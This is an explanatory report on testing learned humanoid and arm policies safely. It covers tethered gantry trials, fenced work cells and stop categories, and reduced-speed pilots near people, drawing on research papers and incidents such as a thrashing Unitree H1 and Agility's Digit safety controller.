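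A policy that continues to learn on a gantry can learn to rely on it. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the gantry with a robot arm that held ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 centimetres tall and weighing 3.4 kilograms, by four elastic ropes. ToddlerBot walked on a treadmill while a sensor at the end of the arm measured the pull on the ropes. The arm followed the humanoid's horizontal movements and slowly lowered it, so that its feet took more and more of its weight. If the humanoid leaned too far or pulled too hard sideways, the arm lifted it and started again.

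The researchers compared this with an arm that stayed at its highest position throughout training. The robot's score rose quickly during training, then dropped sharply in a test with the arm 2 centimetres lower. Starting at the lower height also worked badly, because the robot kept falling and collected little useful data. When the arm didn't follow the robot horizontally, it often dragged the robot back.

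In the final walking test, the vertical pull averaged about 1 newton, or 3% of the robot's weight, after training with gradual lowering, and 2.4 newtons after training with high support. Each result comes from only three training runs with a very light robot, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a full-size humanoid would need an industrial arm or a crane. With any gantry, an engineer watching the robot cannot easily tell how much the rope is helping, but a force sensor like theirs records when the rope tightened and how hard it pulled.

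Without such a record, a team can easily underestimate how often its robot would fall. Tethers caught the robots at the December 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency. According to Robohub, this is why the trials produced few dramatic videos of falls, unlike the later finals.

### Why a walking policy can thrash in the air

A policy trained only on the floor has never received sensor readings from a hanging robot. Pushing with the ankle changed the body's tilt in training, but in the air it moves the foot and hardly affects the body. If the rope holds the robot at a slant, the readings resemble a fall that no correction can stop, and the policy may keep commanding its strongest corrections. Many policies also take their own previous command as an input, so one extreme command can lead to another.

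The legs also meet less resistance. Suppose a knee with a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian has to supply 60 newton-metres to hold the robot up. The policy has learned to set the target 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, beyond the angle it needs, because the robot's weight keeps the joint from reaching the target. In the air, the same torque only has to move the lower leg, which snaps towards the target.

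Not every policy reacts like this, because training doesn't determine how a policy responds to such readings. *HAFO* (2025), which presents a method for training humanoids to withstand strong outside forces, compares its policy with a standard one on a robot hanging from a swinging rope. The standard policy reacted to the normal swing as if the robot were losing its balance, and its emergency movements caused violent oscillations. The HAFO policy started while the robot was hanging and brought it to a stable stand after touchdown.

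A scripted gait doesn't have this problem because it doesn't respond to balance. *Design and Development of a Remotely Wire-Driven Walking Robot* (2025) describes running the complete walking motion in mid-air to check the paths of the feet before putting the robot on the floor. Developers used to this order may expect it to be the cautious choice for a learned policy too, but Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) warns against a similar situation. It forbids lifting the four-legged robot in sport mode because the robot may move unpredictably and injure someone.

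### Two videos of the Unitree H1

In 2025, two widely shared videos showed a Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing 47 kilograms, thrashing about while tethered to a crane.

The July video came from Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages robot fights. Liv, one of the robot's handlers, explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", as Ngo reported in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (2025). Ngo wrote that the whole apparatus crashed to the ground and narrowly missed the technicians, while Fox News reported that the crane nearly collapsed. Liv's explanation fits what engineers would expect. But nobody had independently verified the video, some viewers suspected a publicity stunt, and Unitree did not answer Fox News's questions.

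The cause of the May incident remains unconfirmed. According to Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, the video shows the robot hanging from a crane in a factory, flailing and knocking over equipment until one of two men regains control by adjusting the support. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that a tether at the head may have produced readings like those of a fall, or that the workers may have run a program that went wrong. Fox News reported that investigators had concluded the tether was the cause, but did not name them. TechSpot called the cause unclear and noted that Unitree had not commented.

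TechSpot describes the robot as walking forward while it flailed, so its feet may have been on the floor at first. Boing Boing reports that it stopped moving once the crane lifted it clear. If hanging in the air had been the only cause, lifting the robot should not have helped. The reports would fit better with a rope that held the robot partly upright, or with an operator pressing the stop button just as the crane lifted it. Unitree's four-legged robots also switch to a fall-protection mode when someone lifts them, and the H1 may have a similar function.

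The July explanation supports starting the policy only when the robot's feet are on the floor, a rule that AgiBot and FFTAI, another robot maker, already include in their instructions. The May video supports only a more general rule, that people should stay out of reach of the robot's limbs. The two men were standing within reach, whatever caused the movement.

### Falling without breaking

Switching off the joints is the simplest response when a robot loses its balance, but it makes the robot collapse. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), a Unitree G1 moved a 14.9-kilogram case by swinging it from side to side. All five trials ended after 12 to 22 seconds, when the robot tilted by more than 1 radian (57 degrees) and the controller made the joints passive. The robot fell every time, and the case toppled twice.

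Unitree's rope guidelines warn that pressing the emergency stop without a rope and frame will seriously damage the robot, and that the free warranty doesn't cover this damage. An operator who knows the price of a robot may hesitate to press the button. On a gantry, stopping does little damage, so the team can practise emergency stops and press the button early.

Researchers have therefore trained robots to fall more gently. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a limp collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods compared, with impacts above 400 newtons. *SafeFall* (2025) uses one network to predict a fall and a second to take control of the robot before it lands. On a real G1, the second network used the arms to brace forward falls and turned sideways falls so that the sturdy torso hit the ground first. The policy in *Discovering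 Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spreads the robot's legs to lower its body and forms a triangle with its arm to distribute the impact.

Padding can also protect a robot when it falls. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a padded PM01 humanoid fell and got up more than 30 times in a row without visible damage. The padding reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. However, 30 falls without damage are still compatible with a damage rate of up to about 9.5% per fall.

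These methods mainly protect the robot. A robot that spreads its legs and throws out its arms covers more of the floor as it lands, which could make the fall worse for someone standing nearby.

### Pushing the robot on purpose

A tether also lets researchers provoke falls. They used to do this by shoving or kicking the robot, or by poking it with a hockey stick, which made results hard to compare. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, instead used a machine from car-safety research that drives a 6.4-kilogram ram with compressed air. The ram struck the humanoid Digit from the front, about a metre above the floor, while the robot stepped on the spot, loosely tethered to an overhead rail.

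The researchers tested three controllers with 36 impacts in total. They raised the air pressure step by step and stopped testing each controller after two consecutive falls. The best controller, which used a hand-built model of the robot, withstood an impact with a momentum of 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, about the same as a straight punch by an Olympic boxer. Testing of the controller with a learned planner ended soonest, after nine impacts.

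Harder impacts did not always have worse results. The manufacturer's controller failed at 3.89 metres per second but recovered at 4.23. The learned planner's controller had different outcomes at nearly the same speed, recovering at 3.214 and failing at 3.216. The outcome may depend on where the feet are at impact, so one success at a given strength doesn't show that the robot can withstand every weaker push. A useful test needs many impacts at each strength.

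Weng and colleagues also argue for measuring the ram's momentum before impact instead of the force on the robot. A controller that gives way makes the contact last longer, which lowers the force even when the blow is the same. Because the rail kept Digit from hitting the ground, the researchers had to decide from observation and motion data whether it would have fallen.

Other tests use simpler equipment. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) proposes using a weight on a rope to pull the robot with a set force for a set time, and counting how often it stays up. The experiments covered only a standing robot. A committee of the standards organisation ASTM is developing a test for legged robots. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a trial of that test in which a 500-gram steel ball on a pendulum struck a Unitree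 Go2. The ball always started from the same height, but it hit a slightly different spot each time because the robot's posture varied.

### Before the rope comes off

Tethered trials greatly reduce the risk that a wiring mistake, a wrong joint setting or an early fall will destroy the robot. They also give engineers their first measurements of the complete machine, including how it responds to timing faults that a bench test missed. The strongest evidence comes from runs in which the policy used its final settings and the rope stayed slack. A taut rope can prevent falls, so a team that counts only completed walks may remove the rope before the robot can walk without it.

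The rope and its frame add hazards. The rope can trip the robot or snag a limb, and the frame can topple onto a helper. A robot running a policy trained on the floor can also thrash if someone hoists it without switching it off.

Gantry trials measure little of the danger a robot poses to other people, even when the robot performs well in them. Robots on a gantry usually walk short distances on a flat floor with light loads or none. Without the tether, a robot 1.8 metres tall can fall on anyone within about 1.8 metres, and farther away if it is walking fast or has its arms stretched out.

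## What does a fence make it possible to test?

A fence keeps people away from a robot even if the robot falls, throws its load or stops responding to commands. Engineers can therefore run a learned policy at full speed behind the fence for thousands of hours and let it fail. But because no one is near the robot during these tests, a long run without an accident is poor evidence of how it would behave next to a worker.

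### Inside a guarded work cell

A typical work cell has an interlocked fence, with a switch on every gate. *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, explains that opening a gate stops the robot and the machines connected to it. To restart them, someone has to close the gate and operate a control outside the fence. This kind of stop, called a protective stop, comes from a safety circuit and doesn't depend on the learned policy. Microsoft's rules for its own robots also require that a person inside be able to unlock the gate easily, even without power.

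Totes also have to pass in and out through the fence. At these openings, engineers can install a light curtain, which is a row of light beams, or a laser scanner that monitors an area of floor. If a person crosses the beams or enters the area, the robot stops. These devices detect people but don't block objects, so a tote that slips from a swinging gripper can fly through a light curtain.

Engineers can calculate the reach of an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot has no fixed reach, so a fence has to limit where it can go. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, describes barriers about waist high. A robot 1.75 metres tall could fall partly across such a barrier, so either the robot has to keep away from it or people have to keep clear of the other side.

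### Before the robot runs by itself

Schneider Electric's *Start-Up*, a guide to switching on an industrial robot for the first time, warns that wiring errors, loose mountings and unsuitable settings can cause unexpected movements. Engineers therefore check bolts and cables and clear the cell with the power off, then switch on the power from outside the cell and test the safety devices. Universal Robots' *Pre-Use Assessment* tells users to press each emergency stop, trigger the protective stop and check that the robot stays still until someone resets it. Engineers move the robot only after these tests, and slowly at first.

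Sometimes a trained person has to stand inside the cell while the robot moves, for example to teach an arm its path. According to OSHA's current technical manual, the robot must then be in manual mode, which limits every part of it to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm moves 12.5 centimetres in half a second, which usually leaves time to step aside. The person also holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, since a frightened person may do either.

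Manual mode doesn't suit a walking policy. If each foot spends 40% of the time in the air, it has to move at an average of 2.5 times the robot's walking speed while it is there. To keep its feet within manual mode's speed limit, the robot could walk at no more than about 100 millimetres per second, and a quick step to regain its balance would still be too fast. A policy trained to walk at normal speed may not be able to walk that slowly. For most tests, everyone therefore has to stay outside the fence.

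### What long runs measure

With everyone outside the fence, the team can remove the limits on speed and load and wait longer before pressing the stop button. When a robot is on a gantry or near people, an operator stops it early if it staggers, so nobody learns whether it would have recovered.

*Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* describes a Digit robot that works behind a plexiglass barrier at a car-parts factory in South Carolina, carrying 11-kilogram baskets from a press to a conveyor. Although this is paid work, it produces the same kind of evidence as a long test. Each delivery takes about a minute, and the robot works two four-hour shifts a day. If the return also takes a minute, the robot makes about 240 round trips a day, and a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 round trips appears about every four days.

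Long runs also show how the robot changes with use. Gears loosen, soles wear smooth, and sensors drift. Half a degree of play in the hip of a 90-centimetre leg lets the foot shift by 8 millimetres. If a camera mount slips by one degree, a tote 2 metres away appears 3.5 centimetres from its true position. Engineers can repeat a fixed set of measurements, including stopping distance, every few hundred hours and compare them with the values from the first day.

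Rare objects also turn up, such as a cracked tote or two baskets stuck together. With the robot fenced off, engineers can see whether it tries again, puts the load down or keeps repeating a movement that cannot succeed. If it needs help, they record an intervention.

The number of interventions per hour is more informative than the share of time the robot was working. Automation World's *Agility Robotics* reports an availability of 98% to 100% for Digit in 2025. Over eight hours, 98% leaves about ten minutes of downtime. That could be one repair or 20 half-minute interventions, each of which may require someone to enter the cell.

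Even long runs leave much uncertainty about rare failures. If a robot runs for 1,000 hours without a fall, the 95% upper bound on its fall rate is still about one every 330 hours. To show that falls occur less than once in 10,000 hours, a team would need about 30,000 hours without one, which is equivalent to 15 robots working eight hours a day for a working year of 250 days. The calculation assumes that the policy, the floor and the loads stay the same.

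### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power makes a walking robot collapse, which does little damage on a gantry but can do a lot without one. OSHA's 1987 guide warned that cutting the power can also be dangerous with a fixed arm, which may drop suddenly or fling its workpiece.

The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways to stop a machine, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a two-legged robot.

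| Stop category | Power to the motors | Fixed arm | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes hold the joints, but the arm may leave its path | Falls |
| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | Stops in a controlled way | Can finish its step and settle into a stable position first |
| 2 | Stays on | Holds still, ready to continue | Keeps balancing, so its legs may still move |

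A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so a category 0 stop would be unsafe even with brakes on every joint. A category 1 stop avoids the fall only if the robot reaches a position it can hold without power, such as sitting.

A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered for a moment so that software can bring the robot to a halt, but that software may be the part that has failed. Engineers can set a time limit, after which the safety circuit cuts the power whether or not the robot has stopped. A robot with faulty software would then fall instead of continuing to move.

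A fence lets the team test these stops while the robot is on one foot, turning or carrying a full tote. The team also needs enough stops to catch faults that depend on timing. If the robot falls only when the signal arrives during one particular tenth of its stride, 20 stops at random moments would miss the fault about 12% of the time, while 45 would miss it less than 1% of the time. The team should also trigger stops by opening the gate, pressing each button and cutting the radio link, because each signal takes a different route to the motors.

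### How Digit's stop system changed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of the company's Digit robot had only one safety function, a remote stop button, so stopping the robot depended on a person noticing the problem in time.

Agility then added an external safety controller, a separate computer outside the robot. This created a new risk, because Digit fell whenever its radio link to the controller failed. Machines are normally designed to stop when they lose the safety signal, since a robot with a broken link would otherwise keep moving with no way to stop it. A fixed arm that stops this way usually loses some working time rather than falling.

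The next version of Digit had a separate safety controller inside the robot that could intervene if the main control system made a bad decision. It also had a category 1 stop, which let the robot come to a controlled halt before losing power or after losing communication. Agility Robotics announced both features in March 2025, along with a stop button on the robot and another on a wireless pendant.

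heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the controller's safety functions meet performance level d. This means the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. No fenced run could confirm such a figure. Even at the upper end of this range, 65,000 hours would produce an average of only 0.065 failures. Engineers instead derive the rating from the reliability of the components and the way the circuit checks itself. The rating also doesn't show that Digit will stay upright during a stop, which depends on its legs, its load and its walking software.

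Agility concluded that these measures still did not protect people near the robot well enough, and kept every deployed Digit behind barriers. Its next model, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers, but *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that early access will begin only in mid-2027. Agility is also adding safety systems outside the robot again, including a hand-held stop device from FORT Robotics and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). If the onboard controller works as intended, losing contact with these systems should no longer make the robot fall.

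### Thousands of hours without people

According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours are good evidence that Digit can walk and carry loads in the places where it worked, but almost no evidence of how it would respond to a person in its path. The Digit at the South Carolina factory worked behind plexiglass because it had no equipment for detecting people nearby. Agility is introducing onboard human detection with Digit 5, on the same type of NVIDIA computer that controlled permission in the simulated forklift test.

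In an empty fenced cell, a team can count how often a human detector reports a person who isn't there. To measure how often it misses a person, the team needs people for it to detect. More hours behind the fence would not solve this, because a detector that never reports anyone would keep a perfect record in an empty cell.

The team can learn a little about how well the robot detects people from those outside the fence. If the barrier is transparent or low, workers walking past may appear in the robot's camera images, and engineers can check whether the detector would have picked them up. But these workers are upright and some distance away, so the check doesn't cover someone kneeling behind a shelf or reaching for the tote that the robot is about to grasp.

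Having people nearby would also change the robot's work. A robot that stops twice a day in its cell might stop every few minutes in a shared aisle, each time with a different load and posture. It would then have to restart from positions that rarely occurred behind the fence. Digit 5 also weighs 129 kilograms, about twice the 65 reported for the Digit in South Carolina, so the older robot's falls are a poor guide to the harm the new one could do.

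### The staff who go inside

A fence protects passers-by better than it protects the test team. If a robot needs help every two hours, someone enters the cell four times in an eight-hour day, or about 1,000 times a year.

For maintenance, staff should use lockout, which means switching off the energy supply and locking the switch so that nobody else can turn it on. Switching off the supply to the cell isn't enough for a battery-powered humanoid, because the robot carries its own energy. Staff also have to isolate the battery, which is safe only once the robot is sitting, lying or hanging from a support.

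OSHA's manual states that many robot accidents happen during assembly, installation, testing, programming and maintenance, not in normal operation. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, from the US robotics industry association A3, quotes a standards director who makes the same point about serious injuries. The pattern is plausible because people are close to a powered robot during these tasks. But OSHA bases it on studies from Sweden and Japan that it called recent in its 1987 guide, so the evidence comes from much older machines.

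Newer data are patchy. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, mainly causing finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures. US records of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017 include 41 robot-related deaths. In 78% of these cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

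*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* reports that 75.7% of claims involved robot arms in workspaces shared with people. This figure alone can't show whether fences prevent injuries, because comparing the risks requires knowing how many people worked with each kind of robot. It also doesn't show how often engineers get hurt while testing new robots. According to Claims Journal (2019), the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health said that a lack of standard codes for robot injuries made it hard to establish how often they occur.

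Two fatal accidents show how people get past a fence. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, in 1981. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off. In 1984, a US worker bypassed the interlocked gate by crossing a safety rail to clear up scrap metal, and the back of the robot killed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

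A robot can also be dangerous when it seems to have stopped. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the robot struck him. A robot running a learned policy may be even harder to predict, because it can stand still for a minute and then step suddenly to keep its balance.

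### The G1 that kicked an engineer

In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked an engineer in the groin during a motion test. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, reports that the engineer was wearing a motion-capture suit and the robot was copying his movements when he tried a martial-arts kick. Futurism's *Hacky Sack* reports that the man was next to the robot in an ordinary office, and that the robot's movements lagged his by about a second.

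The cause is uncertain. According to Notebookcheck, the robot missed a turn but still carried out the next kick, which would explain why it was facing the wrong way. *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, includes AI-generated summaries of press reports, one of which attributes the kick to a technical delay and another to an error in measuring distance.

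None of these explanations requires the robot to have chosen a target. It repeated a kick that the man had made himself, and he was within reach. With a delay of one second, a person walking at 1 metre per second is a metre from where he made the movement by the time the robot repeats it. Better tracking might have prevented this kick, but a fence would have protected him whatever the fault was, and he could have worn the suit and controlled the robot from the other side.

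### Risks removed, left and created

A well-built cell removes most of the risk to people who stay outside it, even if the policy is bad. Long runs inside it reduce the risk that worn parts, unusual objects or a badly timed stop will cause a failure later. The fence does little to protect staff who go inside, and the runs barely test whether the robot will overlook or misjudge a person.

The barrier can also trap people. OSHA training slides describe a robot that pinned an employee against the guardrail as it completed an automatic cycle. In what appears to be the 1984 accident, the robot pinned the worker against a "safety pole", and OSHA lists the pole's position among the possible causes. With a fixed arm, designers can leave a gap between the robot's farthest reach and the fence. A walking robot can step into that gap, so anyone in the cell needs a way out as well as room to stand.

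## What does a slower pilot around people prove?

In a reduced-speed pilot, the robot does real work near people while the team limits its speed, force, tasks or area more than in the planned deployment. The pilot can show whether the robot detects real workers and how they behave around it, which months of testing behind a fence cannot. But a lower speed changes how the robot moves and how people treat it, so a successful pilot is good evidence about slow operation but weaker evidence about operation at full speed.

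### What a team can restrict

A pilot of the tote-carrying robot might run at a quarter of its final speed, in one aisle, with half-full totes and only trained staff nearby. Each limit reduces a danger but leaves something untested.

| Limit | Danger it reduces | What the pilot leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hard impacts and long stopping distances | Behaviour at full speed |
| Force | Crushing and pinching | Heavy work, and recoveries that need full torque |
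| Payload | Dropped loads | Balance with a full tote |
| Area | Meetings at blind corners and doors | The rest of the site |
| Hours | The number of people nearby | Busy shifts and shift changes |
| People present | Surprise and misuse | Visitors, new staff and children |

A team learns more by lifting these limits one at a time. If it raises the speed and admits visitors in the same week, and the robot starts stopping more often, engineers cannot easily tell which change caused it.

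### Why speed comes first

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2.$$

A robot at 0.25 metres per second therefore has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 1 metre per second. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, its energy falls from 2 joules to 0.125 joules.

Whether 0.125 joules is low enough depends on what the robot hits. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) limited the energy of an arm working with people to 0.265 joules for a gripper striking a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules if the hand is trapped, and 0.001 joules for a fork that might touch an eye. The slow 4-kilogram arm would meet the first limit, but its energy would be about nine times the second. It would have to slow to about 8 centimetres per second to meet the second limit.

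A speed limit does much less to protect people from a falling robot. Agility's 129-kilogram Digit 5 would have about 65 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 4 joules at 0.25. If it toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 80 centimetres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules at either speed.

### How far away people have to stay

Industrial robot standards describe two ways for a robot to work near people without a fence. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only gently enough not to injure them. With speed and separation monitoring, it has to stop before any contact, so it needs a minimum distance from the nearest person. Leaving out measurement uncertainty, and assuming steady braking, that protective separation distance is

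$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C, \qquad T_s = \frac{v_r}{a}.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to brake, and $a$ is its deceleration. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

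The following example uses illustrative values: a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 3.33 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.2 metres.

| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m | 0.28 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
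| Allowance for reach | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 0.51 m |

The impact energy falls sixteenfold, but the distance only halves, because the person's movement towards the robot accounts for more than half of it. The formula still gives 0.36 metres as the robot's speed nears zero.

Slowing down helps a walking robot even less if it has to finish a step before it can stand still. If that takes one second at either speed, the distance it must keep from people is 2.56 metres at full speed and 2.11 metres at a quarter of it, a reduction of 18%. In a narrow aisle, the robot would have to stop whenever someone came past, however slowly it walked. Its developers would gain more by making it reach a stable position faster than by making it walk more slowly.

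### Why slow success may not predict fast success

Running the same movement faster changes the forces as well as the timing. At $k$ times the speed along the same path, accelerations grow by a factor of $k^2$. If the robot swings a 10-kilogram tote with a peak acceleration of 0.25 metres per second squared during the pilot, its gripper has to supply a sideways force of 2.5 newtons. At four times the speed, the force rises to 40 newtons, and a grip that never slipped in the pilot may fail. Friction can also stop a box when a slow push ends but let it keep sliding after a fast one.

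A learned policy adds another difficulty, because each command depends on readings that the robot's earlier movements produced. Many robot arms run imitation policies, which developers train on recordings of people steering the robot. These policies learn the operator's pace along with the task. If engineers later slow the robot down, the policy receives sequences of readings that were rare or absent in its training.

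### What happens when a policy runs slower than its training

In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real humanoid with four tasks, including stacking a cube and pouring almonds. At normal speed, the policies succeeded in 93.8% of trials. The researchers then slowed the robot by splitting each commanded movement into smaller steps.

| Requested speed | Success with simple slowing | Success with the researchers' correction |
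|---|---|---|
| Half | 82.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.3 times normal | 66.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.2 times normal | 55.0% | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from 80 trials, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the drop to 55%. A team that ran this robot at a fifth of its normal speed would have judged the policy far worse than it was.

The correction slows the robot fully while it moves in a straight line, but less when the planned movement changes direction, as it often does during a grasp. It preserves success partly because the robot slows less than requested. When Hu and colleagues requested a fifth of normal speed, the corrected robot averaged about two-fifths. Their method therefore can't replace a safety limit, which has to hold at every moment, including when the gripper is next to someone's hand.

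Slowing a robot does not always lower its success rate, so a team has to measure the effect for its own policy. The cube-stacking policy succeeded slightly more often at half speed than at normal speed. In a simulated test with a larger model, success stayed between about 61% and 63% at all three reduced speeds, compared with 63.4% at normal speed.

The design of the policy and the braking system can also prevent the problem. Römer and colleagues gave their policies camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that slowing the arm would barely change the network's input. Their safety system calculates where the arm and the person could be over the next few moments. If the two could make unsafe contact, it brakes the arm while keeping it on the policy's planned path.

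Researchers tested the system on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to a printed face. The policies succeeded in about 80% of runs with or without the safety system. They broke the safety limits 56% of the time without it, and the researchers recorded no violations with it. On the sorting task, braking along the path succeeded in 80% of runs. A common alternative, which steers the arm away from people, succeeded in 43% because its detours led to positions that the training recordings did not cover.

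The safety guarantee assumes that people move no faster than a set limit, that the sensors locate them within a known error, and that the robot can pause anywhere on its path. The last assumption holds for an arm bolted to a table but not for a walking robot, which cannot pause in mid-stride.

### What happens when the speed goes up

At the end of the pilot, the team removes the speed limit. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) compared a scripted controller with a policy trained to imitate it. In simulation, a humanoid with a fixed base picked up a small parcel, turned it and pushed it into a slot with 10 millimetres to spare on each side. Both controllers succeeded in all 100 trials at normal speed. At double speed, the script succeeded in 84 and the policy in 53.

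This was a favourable test for the policy, because its training recordings covered every speed from half to double. The arm's joints also stayed far below their speed limits, and most of the policy's failures were parcels left crooked in the slot. If the pilot had run at normal speed and the final job at double speed, the pilot would have given no sign that one controller was much less reliable than the other.

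When Enwerem and colleagues increased the number of training recordings from 50 to 297, success rose from 27% to 100% at normal speed but only from 46% to 53% at double speed. A team that keeps improving its policy during a slow pilot may see its results get better and still be little closer to full speed. The experiment covers one task in simulation, so results may differ on other tasks.

Part of the problem can be mechanical. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) studied a simulated arm whose controller can move the hand at most 5 centimetres per command in any direction. If a faster policy commands a move of 8 centimetres, the arm moves 5 and ends up somewhere the policy did not predict. The researchers retrained policies on recordings sped up by different amounts. On a task of moving a can, 30% of the commands exceeded the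 limit at 1.5 times normal speed, 60% at double speed and 72% at triple speed. Success fell to 87%, 60% and 1% respectively.

Running an existing policy at double speed without retraining lowered success on the can task by 26 percentage points and made successful runs only 13% shorter. The arm was already moving near its limit while it carried the can, so the change mostly sped up the slow approach and the grasp, where precision matters most.

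Li and colleagues also found that performance fell suddenly. They changed the speed during one short stretch of a run and measured how far the arm strayed from its usual path. The success rate stayed near normal until the deviation reached 40 to 90 millimetres, depending on the task, and then dropped to between 15% and 40%. If a real robot behaves the same way, a team that raises its speed in small steps could see steady results until one step causes a sharp drop, even after a good record at 80% of full speed.

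Real robots also fail in new ways at high speed. In *SAIL*, Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) set two kinds of arm to run at five times the speed of their training recordings. Success ranged from 10% to 90% across seven tasks, each run ten times. The arms missed objects, knocked over cups and jerked hard enough to drop fruit, and some paused because the network had not finished computing its next plan. In simulation, a fast arm threw a can out of the work area.

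The researchers then added a system that slows down for delicate movements, tracks the planned path more closely and allows for computing delays. Success rose on six of the seven tasks but fell on wiping a board, probably because the stiffer control worked poorly during continuous contact.

Robots with learned policies can work fast if developers prepare them for it. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, trained policies on selectively sped-up recordings, and these policies ran up to three times faster without succeeding less often. *SpeedTuning* (2026) adds a second network that sets the speed from moment to moment, and reports a speedup of more than 2.4 times. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) reports that a policy with learned timing succeeded more often than one sped up evenly by the same factor. But each method changes the policy or adds a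 component, so a slow pilot of the original policy does not test the faster version.

### Why a walking robot cannot simply run in slow motion

Slowing a robot's movements does not slow its fall. For the humanoid in the tether example, a small lean doubles in 0.4 seconds without support. If engineers stretched a step from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds and the ankles made no correction, the lean would grow about sevenfold before the foot landed.

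Developers therefore usually slow a walking policy by commanding a lower walking speed rather than by making the same movements take longer. The robot then takes shorter steps, and the pilot doesn't test long strides, hard landings or quick turns with a full tote. The policy may also walk badly at speeds below those used in training.

Speeding up whole-body movements evenly is risky too. Li and colleagues had a simulated Unitree G1 reproduce 429 recorded movements. At double speed throughout, it succeeded on 51% of them. When they sped up only the parts where the joints could move faster, it succeeded on 71%, at an average of 2.3 times the original speed.

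### How people change the test

Workers get used to a robot. In the first week they may keep well away from it and watch it closely. After a month without incident, they may brush past it while carrying a box. A pilot that ends after two weeks mostly measures how the robot performs around cautious people.

Habits formed around a slow robot can become dangerous when it speeds up. Suppose workers learn that they can pass 0.6 metres in front of it. In the separation example, that is enough at 0.25 metres per second, but at 1 metre per second the robot needs 1.09 metres. If its sensors work, it will stop every time someone takes the usual shortcut. Managers may then be tempted to shrink the monitored area to keep the work moving.

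Other people come closer out of curiosity. They may step in front of the robot to see whether it stops, wave a hand at its cameras or place an extra box on its tote. Some of this is useful, since no engineer would think of every trick. But if the pilot is limited to trained staff who have promised to follow the rules, the team will see little of it.

The number of encounters also limits what a pilot can show. If the robot meets people 40 times a day for 60 working days, the pilot covers 2,400 encounters. Even if none goes wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 800, which would allow about 12 failures in a year with 10,000 encounters. Twenty workers who each meet the robot 120 times also provide less information than 2,400 strangers, because each worker tends to repeat the same behaviour.

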